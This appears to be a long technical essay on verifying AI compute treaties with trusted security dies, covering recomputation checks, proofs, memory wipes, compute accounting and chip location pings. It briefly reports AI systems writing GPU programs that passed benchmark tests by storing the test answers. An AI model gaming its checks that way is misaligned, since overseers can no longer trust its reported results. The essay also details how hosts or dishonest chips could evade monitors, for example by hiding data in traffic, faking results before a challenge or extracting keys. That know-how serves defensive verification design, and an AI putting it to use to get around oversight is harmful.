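Freivalds' test covers only matrix multiplication. For other operations, Petrie and Aarne propose that the developer declare each step and the data it uses, and that the guarantee processor recompute a random part of each result. The developer could declare the steps in advance or as the program runs. Some models choose which of their components to use based on the data, so their steps must be declared as the program runs.

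Petrie and Aarne suggest a guarantee processor as fast as one of a Blackwell chip's 192 processing units. It could redo at most about 0.5 percent of the accelerator's work, but it can check individual numbers in a result without redoing the whole operation. To check one number in the product of two 8,192 × 8,192 matrices, it needs one row of the first matrix and one column of the second, and performs 8,192 multiplications instead of the 550 billion needed for the full product.

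If a fraction *p* of the results is wrong, one random check misses the errors with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* independent checks all miss them with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of finding at least one error is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If 1 percent of results are wrong, 300 checks have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one error. In general, if a fraction *p* of results are wrong, about 3/*p* checks give the same chance, however large the fleet is. If 0.003 percent of results were wrong and each of the example fleet's 100,000 accelerators ran one check a day, the verifying state would very probably find an error within a day, as long as the errors were spread across the fleet.

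If one of the 67 million numbers in a matrix product is wrong, checking 300 random samples will almost certainly miss it, while Freivalds' test will find it nearly every time if the error exceeds the tolerance. A sensible checker would use Freivalds' test for matrix products and recomputation for everything else.

Petrie and Aarne warn that a result is hard to recompute if it depends on something stored inside the accelerator that the checker cannot read. They add that badly timed checks could leave gaps, and that strict timing rules could prevent developers from running operations in parallel.

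### Committing before the challenge

If the compute die has *r* in advance, it can pass Freivalds' test without multiplying the matrices. It calculates A(B*r*), which takes little computation, and fills every column of C except the last with arbitrary numbers. It then chooses the last column so that C*r* equals A(B*r*). The compute die must therefore commit to C before the checker picks *r*.

*Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing* (2026) describes a safe order of steps for a trusted module that checks a GPU. The module first ties the exact bytes of A and B to its own records and freezes the claimed C. It draws a secret random column and runs the test only after both are done. Afterwards it uses only the frozen copy of C, so the GPU cannot substitute another.

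Random sampling needs the same precaution. Lim and Yong tested a scheme that derived the sample from the commitment itself. An attacker could fake an intermediate result, see which parts the checker would select, and try a different fake if the sample included the false part. With GPT-2, a small language model, each attempt took 12.5 milliseconds. To prevent this, the challenge must come from outside after the commitment, and the host must not be able to submit several commitments for one job and pick one whose sample misses the false part. A security die could generate the challenge only then, so that the compute die could not extract it beforehand through the shared power supply. A refusal to answer must count as a failed check.

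The checker also needs the true A and B. If the compute die supplies all three matrices, it can send a correct set from some other calculation. A security die in the path can record what enters and leaves the package, but most intermediate results stay in memory. The security die can read that memory only through the compute die, which may return false contents.

A chain of commitments deals with much of this problem. The compute die commits to the result of every step, and each result is the input to the next. The first input and last output must match what the security die recorded at the package's edge. The compute die can still invent intermediate results, but if the final output is false, at least one step in the chain must have an output that does not follow from its input.

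Finding that step may take many audits. Lim and Yong divided a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model into 163 parts. Each audit checked the first and last parts, plus three of the other 161 at random, so it had a 3/161, or 1.9 percent, chance of checking a single false part among those 161. If the same cheating continued, it would take 160 independent audits to catch it with 95 percent probability.

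### Verifiable ASICs

*Verifiable ASICs* (Wahby, Howald and colleagues, 2016) offers the closest model for a security die that checks a compute die (an ASIC is a chip built for one job). The paper considers a government or company that needs a modern chip but does not trust any factory able to make it. The buyer orders the fast chip anyway and has a trusted factory make a second, much slower chip on an old process. The fast chip must supply a proof with every result, and the slow chip checks it.

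For the proof, the designers express the calculation as layers of additions and multiplications in a finite field. The slow chip sends the fast chip a random challenge about the final layer, and the response turns the claim about that layer into a claim about the one before it. The two chips repeat this layer by layer back to the inputs, which the slow chip already has and can check itself. If the fast chip gave a wrong result, it would have to make false claims at every layer, and the last of them would almost certainly conflict with the inputs. Making the layers wider adds very little to the slow chip's work, apart from reading more inputs and outputs.

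Wahby and colleagues designed hardware for both chips, assuming a 350-nanometre process for the slow one and a 7-nanometre process for the fast one, and estimated the resources needed by simulation and modelling. The pair did two to three times better than doing the whole calculation on the older process for large number-theoretic transforms (a relative of the Fourier transform), and about twice as well for several hundred elliptic-curve multiplications at once. These gains required more than a decade's difference in technology between the two chips. Verification still took orders of magnitude more resources than using the fast chip unchecked, which is the comparison that matters for AI because no developer would otherwise train a frontier model on 350-nanometre chips.

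The slow chip also needed precomputed data, enough to fill a 10-terabyte hard drive about once a day in one example. A follow-up by several of the same researchers, *Full Accounting for Verifiable Outsourcing* (Wahby, Ji and colleagues, 2017), calls the daily delivery of hard drives "preposterous" and counts precomputation in the overhead instead. Its system breaks even at about 30 identical calculations in parallel and handles calculations 500 times larger than the earlier system could. For large enough batches, the fast chip does about ten times the work of the plain calculation. The researchers still describe the absolute overhead as very high.

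AI involves many identical calculations, but its floating-point arithmetic and comparisons are hard to express in a finite field. Both systems also assume that the fast chip can influence the slow one only through their official connection. Wahby and colleagues suggest that ensuring this may require separate power supplies and electromagnetic shielding, which are harder to provide inside an AI package.

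Later systems mostly use a simpler method. *Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference* reports that designs pairing a protected processor with a GPU typically use Freivalds' test, which does not require the GPU to produce a proof.

### Proofs for language models

A zero-knowledge proof can show that a particular committed model produced a particular output, without revealing the model. The compute die could generate the proof itself, because even dishonest hardware has almost no chance of producing a valid proof of a false statement. This makes the method attractive for closed silicon, but it is expensive. Lim and Yong's prototype uses the same kind of mathematics, although it does not yet hide the model's data. They report these times for inputs and outputs of at most eight tokens in total:

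| Model | Parts proved | Time to prove | Time to verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama, 1.1 billion parameters | 7 of 47 | 277 seconds | 1.7 seconds |
| TinyLlama, 1.1 billion parameters | All 47 | 1,256 seconds | 17.7 seconds |
| Llama 2, 70 billion parameters | 5 of 163 | 1,259 seconds | 46.3 seconds |

Ordinary server processors generated all these proofs. The times for the largest model leave out more than 12 hours the server spent running it in whole-number arithmetic. The checker did not need a copy of the model's weights, but a check that took 46 seconds on a large server would take far longer on a small security die.

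GPUs can speed up the proofs. zkLLM, a system from 2024, takes about 803 seconds on one GPU to prove a single pass through a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, or about 107 proofs a day. If the example fleet's host set aside 100 accelerators of similar speed, 0.1 percent of the total, they could produce about 10,700 proofs a day. If no proof failed that day, the result would show with 95 percent confidence that the host had misreported less than 0.03 percent of its requests. Larger models would need more time per proof, and proving a whole training run would take far too much computation, so a treaty would have to rely on samples there too.

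### Repeating a computation exactly

Rerunning a computation takes much less compute than proving it correct. If a correct rerun always gives exactly the same digits, the checker needs no tolerance, so a compromised die can't slip small errors past it.

Until recently, a language model could answer the same question differently even with randomness switched off. *LLM-42* (2026) attributes this to GPU programs adding numbers in different orders depending on how many requests they are processing together. In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab released programs that always use the same order. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that an 8-billion-parameter model using them gave identical outputs in 1,000 runs but produced about 61.5 percent less text per second. The developers of SGLang, a widely used program for running language models, later cut that loss to about 34 percent.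 *LLM-42* instead generates text at full speed, then recalculates it in a fixed arrangement before release and goes back to correct the text if the two versions differ.

Sometimes the host may not lose any speed. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) found that unmodified software on Nvidia GPUs already repeats its results exactly, with rare exceptions, if the inputs, GPU model, software versions, number format and division of work among the GPUs stay the same. For an audit, the host would mainly have to record these settings and which requests ran together.

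Other work has made exact repetition less dependent on such records. *Vosti* (2026) notes that several major inference systems now offer modes that remove this variation. *BlockLock* (2026) proves that a request's results do not depend on the other requests sharing the machine if the software meets three conditions, including a fixed order of addition. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) obtained identical results on three Nvidia architectures for one major type of calculation, a model's linear layers. An auditor could then repeat that part of the work on a different type of GPU from the host's.

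Training is harder to repeat exactly. *Kernel Contracts* cites a measurement in which fixing the order of addition slowed one important training calculation by up to 37.9 percent. But *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* describes a fully repeatable version of reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model learns from scores on its own answers.

### Withholding the claimed answer

A security die is far too small to rerun a large language model, but it can supervise another accelerator that does so. The second accelerator may be just as untrusted as the first, provided that the security die withholds the answer it is checking:

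1. The first compute die commits to its inputs and its result.
2. The security die picks a computation at random and sends only the inputs to the second accelerator.
3. The second accelerator performs the computation and returns its own result.
4. The security die compares the two results.

If the second accelerator had the claimed result, it could send back a copy without doing the work. When the result is withheld, the easiest way to match a correct one is to do the computation. A false result would pass only if the second accelerator produced the same false result.

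Two compute dies from the same master design could return the same false result by following the same hidden rule for when and how to falsify it. The first die could also hide instructions for the second in the last digits of the inputs. If the security die can reproduce those inputs exactly from an earlier committed step, there are no spare digits to hold a message. The second accelerator must also have no network connection to the first, and preferably no shared power supply.

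An accelerator from a different designer would be much less likely to contain the same hidden rule, but chips from different companies can give different outputs even when neither contains such a rule. *Kernel Contracts* cites a comparison of 87,840 model variants in which Huawei's Ascend 910B gave different outputs from Nvidia's H200 for 5.1 percent of the models. Some of these differences came from faulty software, so the two states would have to agree on what counts as a match before the first audit.

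The computations could be repeated without leaving the host's country, in a small cluster that both sides guard. Baker and colleagues list such clusters among the infrastructure that states have yet to build. Repeating one computation in 1,000 from the example fleet would take about 100 accelerators.

### Errors on rare inputs

Laboratory tests are unlikely to trigger a hidden function that is activated only by one particular input. If that input were a 64-bit pattern, a laboratory testing a billion patterns a second would need almost 600 years to test them all. *Kernel Contracts* describes a similar problem in software, where AI systems wrote GPU programs that passed a benchmark's tests. Some of these programs appeared to run 50 to 120 times faster because they exploited flaws in the tests, for example by storing the answers to the test inputs.

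Checking the accelerator's real work has an advantage over laboratory tests, because the function can act only when the pattern appears in that work. If the security die applies Freivalds' test to every matrix product, it will almost certainly catch a large error the first time one occurs. If it samples only 0.5 percent of the work, a single error has a 99.5 percent chance of being missed. Sampling therefore deters a host that needs thousands of false results to disguise a training run, but not a saboteur who needs only one, such as a wrong answer to a military question.

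Accidental errors would also make sabotage somewhat harder to detect. *Kernel Contracts* reports that silent data corruption, in which faulty hardware gives a wrong result without warning, interrupted Meta's Llama 3 training six times in 54 days. At the same rate, the example fleet would have about 20 such interruptions in the 29 days it needs to reach the training cap, and some errors might never interrupt training.

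After a failed check, investigators could repeat the computation on several other compute dies. A random fault would be unlikely to recur on all of them. A hidden function that responds only to the input would give the same wrong result on every die of that design but not on a different design. If the function also depended on the date, however, it might no longer be active by the time investigators repeated the computation.

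### Correct results and total work

Even a perfect check shows only that the results of the declared work are correct, not whether the compute die did other work. If the host declares only half of its operations and performs them correctly, every declared result will pass. Lim and Yong state that even checking every part of a calculation does not prove how much physical computation took place.

To enforce a cap on training, the verifying state needs to know that the host did no more work than it declared. Correct results are only evidence that the host did at least a certain amount, and that evidence is imperfect because the compute die may have stored a result earlier or received it from another machine.

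## Can undeclared work on the compute die be ruled out?

Baker and colleagues divide the checking of a host's declarations into two tasks. The first is to confirm that the declared work happened as described. The second is to confirm that the declarations omit no large computation, either on known machines or in hidden data centres. A security die can help only with the known machines.

Completeness is harder to show than correctness. An auditor can pick a declared result at random and recompute it, but an undeclared computation leaves nothing to pick. Petrie and colleagues therefore suggest proving the negative by addition. The host produces receipts for all its work, and the operations on them must add up to the total capacity of its data centres. The room left for hidden work is

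the most the hardware could have done − the work the host has proved it did.

Suppose the host of the example fleet leaves a tenth of its capacity undeclared for 90 days. The hidden work comes to

0.1 × 4 × 10¹⁹ × 7.8 × 10⁶ seconds ≈ 3 × 10²⁵ operations,

or almost a third of the training cap. To rule out a hidden run at the full cap over a year, the verifying state would have to account for all but about 8 percent of the fleet's capacity.

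The first figure in the subtraction may be too low, because a closed die may be capable of more than is listed on its data sheet. Manufacturers often sell large chips with some sections switched off, and a dishonest designer could leave those sections available to a hidden function. Baker and colleagues suggest comparing new chips with known ones. For a more precise figure, auditors could scan a sample to work out how many operations the chip can do per clock cycle, and measure the clock speed from its electromagnetic emissions. Counting arithmetic units is much less work than proving that a design has no backdoor, but it still requires taking the compute die apart.

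The second figure may be too high, because the host can pad its declarations. It could claim to have run the same job several times, submit code full of calculations that the die skips, or declare text generation whose output it can predict with less computation. Baker and colleagues would limit duplicate jobs, inspect the code and require the host to reproduce intermediate results. They expect the skipped calculations to be the hardest to catch.

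### Tracing the work behind a result

A host could also declare all its work and still break the cap by declaring one large training run as several unrelated small ones. Petrie and Aarne propose a distributed operation count to prevent this. It relies on the tables described earlier, in which each interlock lists the accelerators that could have influenced its data and how much work each had done. To start a new count, the operator switches every accelerator off for long enough to clear its memory. When each accelerator restarts, its interlock creates a new session identifier and sets that session's count to zero.

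Suppose accelerator A performs 5 units of work and sends the result to B, which performs 3. B's table then shows 5 for A and 3 for B. If A performs another 4 units without sending anything, B's entry for A stays at 5, which is correct because the later work cannot have affected B's result. Counts only rise, so the highest count that has reached an accelerator covers all the work that could have influenced it.

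Each accelerator's entry takes 28 bytes, 16 for an identifier and 12 for a count, so a table for a million accelerators would be about 30 megabytes. The example fleet's table would be about 3 megabytes, a small addition to messages that are often gigabytes in size.

Large messages need an extra rule because the compute die may keep working while they are being sent. The interlock adds an allowance for this work to the count it sends, and stops the message if the die exceeds that allowance.

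Data from outside the cluster is a bigger problem, since the host could save a half-trained model, bring it back as "training data" and restart the operation count from zero. The audited hashes described earlier could expose this. Alternatively, Petrie and Aarne would delay incoming data. With a cap of 10²⁶ operations and a three-month delay, a host trying to reach 10²⁷ by restarting ten times would need at least 30 months.

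Petrie and Aarne note that the count probably misses work towards messages that an accelerator never sends, such as failed attempts at writing synthetic training examples. The table measures the work behind a particular result, so it cannot show the fleet's total work. For that, every security die would also have to report its own accelerator's total.

### If the local count is false

These tables are only as accurate as each interlock's count for its own accelerator. Petrie and Aarne suggest getting this count from performance counters, a scan of the programs sent to the accelerator, or an estimate based on power use. A dishonest designer could make any of these methods produce a count that is too low.

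The record of which accelerators influenced which does not depend on the count. The interlocks create the identifiers and attach the tables themselves, so a compute die cannot remove its own entry. Even data hidden inside permitted traffic arrives with a table that lists its sender.

This record can give an upper limit without any counters, provided that the interlocks also log how long each session lasted. Suppose a result could have drawn on 1,000 accelerators for 90 days. At the H100's peak rate they could have performed at most

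1,000 × 7.8 × 10⁶ × 1.98 × 10¹⁵ ≈ 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations,

or 15 percent of the cap. The result would be within the limit even if the dies were secretly six times as fast as their data sheet states. With more than about 6,500 accelerators, however, the same calculation exceeds the cap, and the verifying state would need a believable count after all.

The record is most useful when the host keeps its projects apart. If the whole fleet shares data for one commercial service, every table soon lists all 100,000 accelerators, and the limit becomes useless.

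A dishonest die could also keep data through the restart that begins each session, defeating the restart's purpose. This would take memory that survives a power cut, which would be unusual on a leading-edge compute die. But the largest Llama 3 model's 810 gigabytes, spread across the fleet, come to 8.1 megabytes per die, and a designer might find room for that much. The pieces would then reappear in new sessions with counts close to zero. The security dies could prevent this by keeping their old tables after a restart, but honest projects would then inherit the history of whatever ran on the machines before them.

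### Filling the memory

A long training run has to store its model between steps. If the verifying state could force the host to overwrite all the memory in a cluster at once, and no copy had left the building, a hidden run would have to start over. With a wipe every week, the undeclared tenth of the example fleet could put at most about 2.4 × 10²⁴ operations into one model.

samdorey, in *Memory Wipes*, describes tests of a way to prove that a wipe has happened on hardware the verifying state does not trust. The machine fills its memory with random-looking numbers. The verifying state then asks for the contents of randomly chosen locations and allows very little time for each answer. A machine that used some of the space for anything else would be missing some of the numbers.

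Sending the numbers from outside to a rack with 500 terabytes of memory and storage would take two to three hours over a 400-gigabit-per-second link. The tests instead had the machine generate them from a short starting value. The machine could then cheat by discarding a number and recalculating it when asked. To prevent this, each number is a hash of earlier ones, arranged so that recalculating a missing number takes many steps. In the test, a missing number needed at least 65,536 hashes, and the processor could compute only about 40,900 in the one millisecond allowed.

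From tests on Nvidia's H200, samdorey estimates that wiping the working memory of a GB200 tray, a newer Nvidia server unit, would take 43 minutes. A weekly wipe would take up about 0.4 percent of the host's time. Wiping disks takes much longer. One test drive advertised at 4,000 megabytes a second averaged about 160 once its fast cache was full, and wiping a tray's 15 terabytes could take more than 24 hours. Keeping the disks elsewhere, behind the interlocks, would avoid most of that delay, but the verifying state would then have to check what the host stored on them.

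The method depends on the closed die in two ways. First, the die must not be able to hash much faster than the tests suggest. A hidden circuit 1.6 times as fast as the test processor could recalculate a missing number in time. The remedy is to lengthen the recalculation. By the scaling samdorey gives, making it 16 times longer would add only a little over half to the time spent generating numbers.

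Second, the verifying state must know how much memory there is. The wipe would miss any undocumented memory, as well as the space occupied by the software that performs it. samdorey hopes to get that space below one gibibyte. If every tray of four accelerators kept that much, the example fleet would have about 27 terabytes of unwiped memory, enough for 33 copies of the Llama model. After the wipe, the host would have to reassemble any data spread across the trays, and the interlocks would detect a burst of traffic.

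*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* describes a milder version that works while the accelerator is in use. It keeps a large block of random data in the GPU's own memory and queries it at unpredictable times. Reading 60 gigabytes takes about 20 milliseconds from an H100's memory but nearly half a second over its PCIe link, so a late answer suggests that the host has moved the block to make room for something else. An honest host cannot use that memory either, but Baker and colleagues suggest using the declared model's own weights as the test data, since they have to be in memory anyway.

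### Adding up the capacity

Baker and colleagues' simplest form of compute accounting compares the hours each chip ran with the hours the declared work should have taken. The expected hours depend on how efficiently the host used its chips, so a host that ran its declared work faster than it admitted would have hours left over for undeclared work.

The verifying state should therefore assume that the host is efficient, but this can make an honest but inefficient host look guilty. The example fleet runs at about a fifth of its peak rate. If the verifying state assumed that a good operator could reach half of the peak, the host's declared work would explain only 40 percent of its chip-hours. At that higher rate, the unexplained hours would be enough for 4.6 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days, more than four times the cap. Baker and colleagues propose helping such hosts run their chips more efficiently,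 possibly with compensation. Even then, the peak rate used in the calculation comes from the designer unless auditors have scanned the die.

Another approach is to use up the spare capacity. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* sets the GPU a stream of puzzles and measures how long the answers take. Some of the puzzles are matrix multiplications, which occupy the same circuits as AI work. On Nvidia's T4, an older data-centre GPU, running a language model at the same time slowed the answers, and a 7-billion-parameter model slowed them more than a 1.1-billion-parameter one. The paper presents the timings as heuristic indicators, not proof. A die with undisclosed arithmetic units could solve the puzzles on its advertised units and do hidden work on the others. Keeping a whole fleet busy with puzzles would also waste a lot of electricity.

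Power meters outside the package are the most independent check. But to convert their readings into operations, the verifying state must know how much energy the die uses per operation, which varies with the type of work, the temperature and the clock speed. If the designer overstated that energy, the host could hide extra work.

### Work whose results cannot get out

If hidden work cannot be ruled out, making it useless may be enough. A secretly trained model does the host little good if it can never leave the data centre and nobody outside can use it.

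*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* takes this approach, with a gateway on every link between a data centre and the outside world. The gateway hashes the contents of each message and sends the hashes to the verifying state, which can later demand the data behind any of them. A guarded cluster then recomputes the declared work to check whether it produces exactly the same data. The gateway replaces the parts of a message that nobody can recompute, such as the numbers that identify a connection, with random values that the two sides generate together. It also evens out the timing of messages.

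This barrier requires very little of the compute die, but it does require guards and physical monitoring to ensure that no other link leaves the building, and exact recomputation of everything sent out. Information can still enter freely because users may type anything, so the host could send instructions to a hidden program.

The barrier also works only while the host wants to avoid detection. A host could finish a forbidden model, leave it in the data centre for months, and remove it on the day the host openly abandoned the treaty. Regular memory wipes would make that much harder.

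### Training with little communication

The argument about results also applies inside the data centre, because the accelerators in a large training run have to exchange results constantly. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests dividing a fleet into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and very slow links between groups and to the outside. The slow links could carry a model's text output but not the corrections exchanged in training. At the example fleet's rate, one group would need about 62 years to reach the cap, so a hidden run would have to combine many groups.

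Suppose 78 groups, about a tenth of the fleet, were secretly used to train a model the size of the largest Llama 3. In ordinary training, each group would send 810 gigabytes of corrections after every 10-second step, or 81 gigabytes a second. A group that writes 20,000 tokens a second for customers, at roughly 200 bytes per token including packaging, needs only 4 megabytes a second. A limit of 4 megabytes a second would be about 20,000 times too low for the hidden training run.

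Low-communication training has removed much of that margin. In DiLoCo, a 2023 method from Google DeepMind researchers, each group trains on its own for hundreds of steps between exchanges. A 2025 version, Streaming DiLoCo, sends the model in portions while training continues and shortens each number to four bits. For models with billions of parameters, it cut the required bandwidth by a factor of about 100 and kept quality similar. If the hidden run could exchange four-bit corrections every 500 steps, each group would need about 40 megabytes a second, only ten times the limit.

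That is still too much for a group that only serves text, particularly since the host would have to disguise all of it as customer traffic. But a declared training cluster has fast links. Hiding data in 0.01 percent of the traffic on each accelerator's network link would give a group of 128 about 1.6 gigabytes a second, 40 times what the hidden run would need. The interlocks' tables would show that the groups had influenced one another, but the declared training would already explain that.

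Low-communication methods also make it risky to exempt small data centres. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that several sites with around 5,000 chips each could carry out a large run together, and that inspectors may have to monitor even relatively small sites.

### Inference needs very little bandwidth

Inference, the everyday use of a trained model, hardly requires accelerators to exchange data outside the group that holds the model, and its output is small. A 100,000-word report, for example, is less than a megabyte of text. A hidden channel using 0.01 percent of the bandwidth of one H100's network link would send it out in under a tenth of a second. Even a limit of one megabyte a second for the whole data centre would delay it by less than a second.

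Whether a small amount of undeclared work matters depends on what the model can do. The online essay *notes on software based compute usage verification* asks whether owners could use cryptography to prove that a GPU did little besides an allowed computation, such as inference. It acknowledges that inference may itself be dangerous if the model is already powerful, since people could use it for, say, cyberattacks or bioterrorism. One forbidden answer might then be enough to cause harm, and the host would need only a few accelerators for a short time to produce it. That is far less compute than the error in any estimate of the fleet's capacity.

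Exact recomputation at the gateway is the most promising defence against hidden inference because it restricts even very small messages. It works best for text that a declared model generated from recorded inputs. Fault reports, temperature readings and other diagnostic data cannot be recomputed, so the treaty would have to limit how much of it the host may send. Even if the limit were one megabyte a day, a report produced by hidden inference could still get out.

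## Which treaty claims survive a dishonest compute die?

A dishonest compute die does not damage every treaty claim equally. It can falsify an operation count, for example, but it cannot sign with a key it does not hold. Three questions help to sort the claims:

1. Does the security die observe the fact itself, or does it only repeat what the compute die reports?
2. In which direction can the compute die push the error? If the error can only make an honest host look guilty, inspectors can clear it up. An error that makes a guilty host look honest is much worse.
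3. Does a cheat gain from silence? The host gains little by blocking a message if its absence leads to an inspection. But if the violation is work that nobody reported, no message goes missing.

An operation count taken from the compute die is unreliable if that die is dishonest. The security die never sees the operations, so the compute die can report too few, and leaving work out of the count raises no alarm. Claims about location are much more reliable.

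### Locating the security die

To check where an accelerator is, a server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the security die a new random number. The security die signs the number and returns it. The landmark checks the signature and measures how long the round trip took. Light travels about 300 kilometres per millisecond in a vacuum, and a one-millisecond round trip leaves at most half a millisecond for each direction. The security die must therefore be within

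0.5 × 300 = 150 kilometres

of the landmark. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, notes that light in optical fibre covers only about 200 kilometres per millisecond, which would reduce the limit to 100 kilometres. But radio signals travel faster than light in fibre, so only the vacuum figure is safe against a determined host.

If the compute die relays both messages, it cannot answer for the security die, because it lacks the key, and it cannot prepare an answer in advance, because the number is new each time. Delaying the messages only makes the accelerator seem farther away than it is, so a security die 1,000 kilometres from the landmark cannot appear to be within 150. Dropping the messages does not help the host either, provided the treaty counts an accelerator as present only while it keeps answering.

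This protection applies to an upper limit on distance, but many location systems instead estimate a position from typical internet delays to several landmarks. An attacker can shift that estimate by delaying some replies more than others. IAPS cites an experiment in which added delays moved a device's apparent position by up to 1,000 kilometres, with a 74 percent chance of avoiding detection. An attacker can also make a distant chip seem closer by leasing dark fibre, a private line without the usual congestion and detours. For these reasons, IAPS doubts that timing can reliably locate chips held by a capable adversary in every case. A strict speed-of-light limit avoids both problems. Each landmark's limit defines a circle that must contain the chip, and extra delay can only make the circles larger.

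However, many honest chips will fail the test. IAPS applied the vacuum limit to real internet delays and suggests that the test could fail to confirm a nearby device in more than half of cases. Internet traffic often takes long detours. The average round trip between Seoul and Shanghai is about 356 milliseconds, which would allow a distance of 53,000 kilometres, more than the circumference of the Earth. Landmarks therefore must be close to the data centre and directly connected to it. Near a border they must be closer still. Gdansk in Poland is about 100 kilometres from Kaliningrad in Russia, so a landmark in Gdansk can rule out Kaliningrad only if the reply arrives in less than 0.67 milliseconds.

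The measured response time also includes the time the security die takes to sign. If signing takes a millisecond, even a chip in the next room cannot pass a one-millisecond test. The security die can avoid this delay by preparing a secret random number beforehand. When the challenge arrives, the die combines it with the secret number, which takes almost no time, and returns the result. It then signs a record of the exchange, which the landmark can check later.

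The landmarks need protection, because anyone who controls one can report a false time. In a study that IAPS cites, manipulating a third of the landmarks moved the estimated position by about 700 kilometres. The danger is greater under a treaty because useful landmarks have to be on or near the host's territory, where its agents can reach them. The verifying state could put some in its embassy or consulates, if these are close enough to the data centres, and others in sealed boxes that its inspectors visit.

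### Keeping the two dies together

The timing test locates the security die, but it locates the accelerator only if nobody has separated the security die from the compute die. A host could leave 10,000 security dies in the declared building, connected to power and a network, and use the compute dies somewhere else. An ordinary compute die might not start without its security die, but a dishonest designer could make one that starts alone. Routing the compute die's traffic through the security die does not prevent this, because the host could wire the removed compute dies directly to one another.

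Location claims therefore depend on the seal around the package, and inspectors have to check a sample of seals. If the host had separated the dies in 10 percent of packages, inspectors who checked 29 packages at random would have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of them.

The key must also stay in the security die. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls key extraction the main security issue for remote location checks, because anyone who extracts the key can fake the chip's location. A computer beside the landmark could then respond in place of an accelerator anywhere in the world.

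### Location checks on today's chips

Governments have become interested in location checks mainly because of smuggling. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports a successful demonstration on Nvidia's H100, using Google's cloud servers as landmarks. IAPS expected a software-only system to cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Transformer cites a larger IAPS estimate of $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the landmarks, based on 100 to 500 new servers at about $25,000 a year each.

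Nvidia already has part of the technology in a product, Fleet Intelligence, which it announced in December 2025. The tool monitors chips across data centres and could indicate which country a chip is in. In November 2026 Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman, said Nvidia representatives had privately told him that the company could implement the tracking a proposed US law would require, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). Nvidia did not confirm his account. In March, its trade association had called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

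CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (Georgetown University, September 2026) is more measured. It rates timed pings, with physical inspections to follow up leads, as the most robust and feasible approach, but argues that the approach has significant shortcomings that have received too little attention. It recommends that a certified third party run the landmarks to avoid conflicts of interest.

In these systems, the H100's identity key is stored in Nvidia's closed processor. American regulators can accept that because they mostly trust Nvidia, but Chinese inspectors checking H100s in the United States could not. Nvidia might have kept copies of the keys, which it could use to answer the inspectors' queries from anywhere. An audited security die that generates its own key would remove much of this doubt.

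The proposed law is the Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* explains that the bill covers high-performance chips in two export-control categories and would make exporters report credible evidence of diversion. It was not yet law in mid-November 2026, when Congress was considering it and two other chip security bills for the annual defence act, whose final text was due in December. The version that a House committee passed in March gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a security mechanism on exported chips, according to Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026). The original bill allowed 180 days.

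The committee's version would let the department choose pings or settle for periodic on-site audits. Rehman objects that owners could move incriminating equipment before a predictable visit. The bill does not require chips to stop working in the wrong country. *The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the bill by the campaign group CAIS Action Fund, quotes a clause under which the bill cannot be read as requiring kill switches or geofencing. The requirement also applies only to chips sent to or moved within foreign countries, whereas a treaty registry would have to include American accelerators at home.

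### Verdicts on the other claims

The table assumes that the security die's keys remain secret, that nobody has opened the packages, and that the compute die's designer is helping the host. For the last claim, about confidentiality, it assumes instead that the designer is helping the verifying state. "In the path" means that every data link out of the package crosses the security die.

| Claim | Security die beside the path | Security die in the path | Extra check needed |
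|---|---|---|---|
| This security die is genuine | Holds | Holds | None beyond the audit and leakage tests |
| This accelerator exchanged data only with listed partners | Fails | Holds | If beside the path: vetted monitors on every cable |
| This output came from the declared model | Fails | Fails | Recomputation of outputs; if beside the path, also an independent record of what was sent |
| This training run stayed under the cap | Fails | Holds for small clusters, fails for large ones | Recomputation of training steps |
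| No undeclared work took place | Fails | Fails | Accounting for total capacity, which gives only an upper limit |
| The chip stops when its licence lapses | Fails | Loses its connections but may keep calculating | A power switch inside the seal |
| The verifying state learns only what was agreed | Holds except for slow leaks | Holds except for slow leaks | Fixed reports at fixed times, through the host's own filter |

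The claim that the security die is genuine survives, because the compute die can block the answer to a challenge but cannot forge one. A successful answer shows that the security die came from the production line both sides audited, but not that anyone scanned that particular die. Aarne and Petrie propose giving each customer a random selection of finished devices, so that a host that had corrupted one batch could not arrange to buy it.

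*Listed partners.* If the security die is beside the data path, the compute die can send data to an unlisted accelerator without reporting it. An interlock handles every message itself, so it can refuse the connection and log the attempt. An interlock only on the network card would not be enough. Where the security die is beside the path, the best substitute is probably the network tap that Baker and colleagues describe, a device vetted by both sides that intercepts data between chips. Engineers could add taps to existing machines, but inspectors would have to be sure they had found every cable.

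*Declared model.* An interlock can show that a certain output left the accelerator after certain inputs went in. It cannot show which model produced the output, because that happened inside the compute die. Recomputing outputs with the declared model fills this gap, and it is more effective when the security die is in the output path, because the host then cannot choose which outputs the auditors see. If the security die is beside the path, the compute die could give it the declared model's answer and send the customer a different one. Auditors would then need a separate record of what left the building, for instance from a gateway. In either position, if a single substitution would matter, the checker has to recompute every output rather than a sample.

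The compute die's counters can undercount in the host's favour, so a low count does not prove that a training run stayed under the training cap. But if the interlocks show that a group of fewer than about 6,500 H100s did the work, that group could not have reached the cap in 90 days, even at peak rate.

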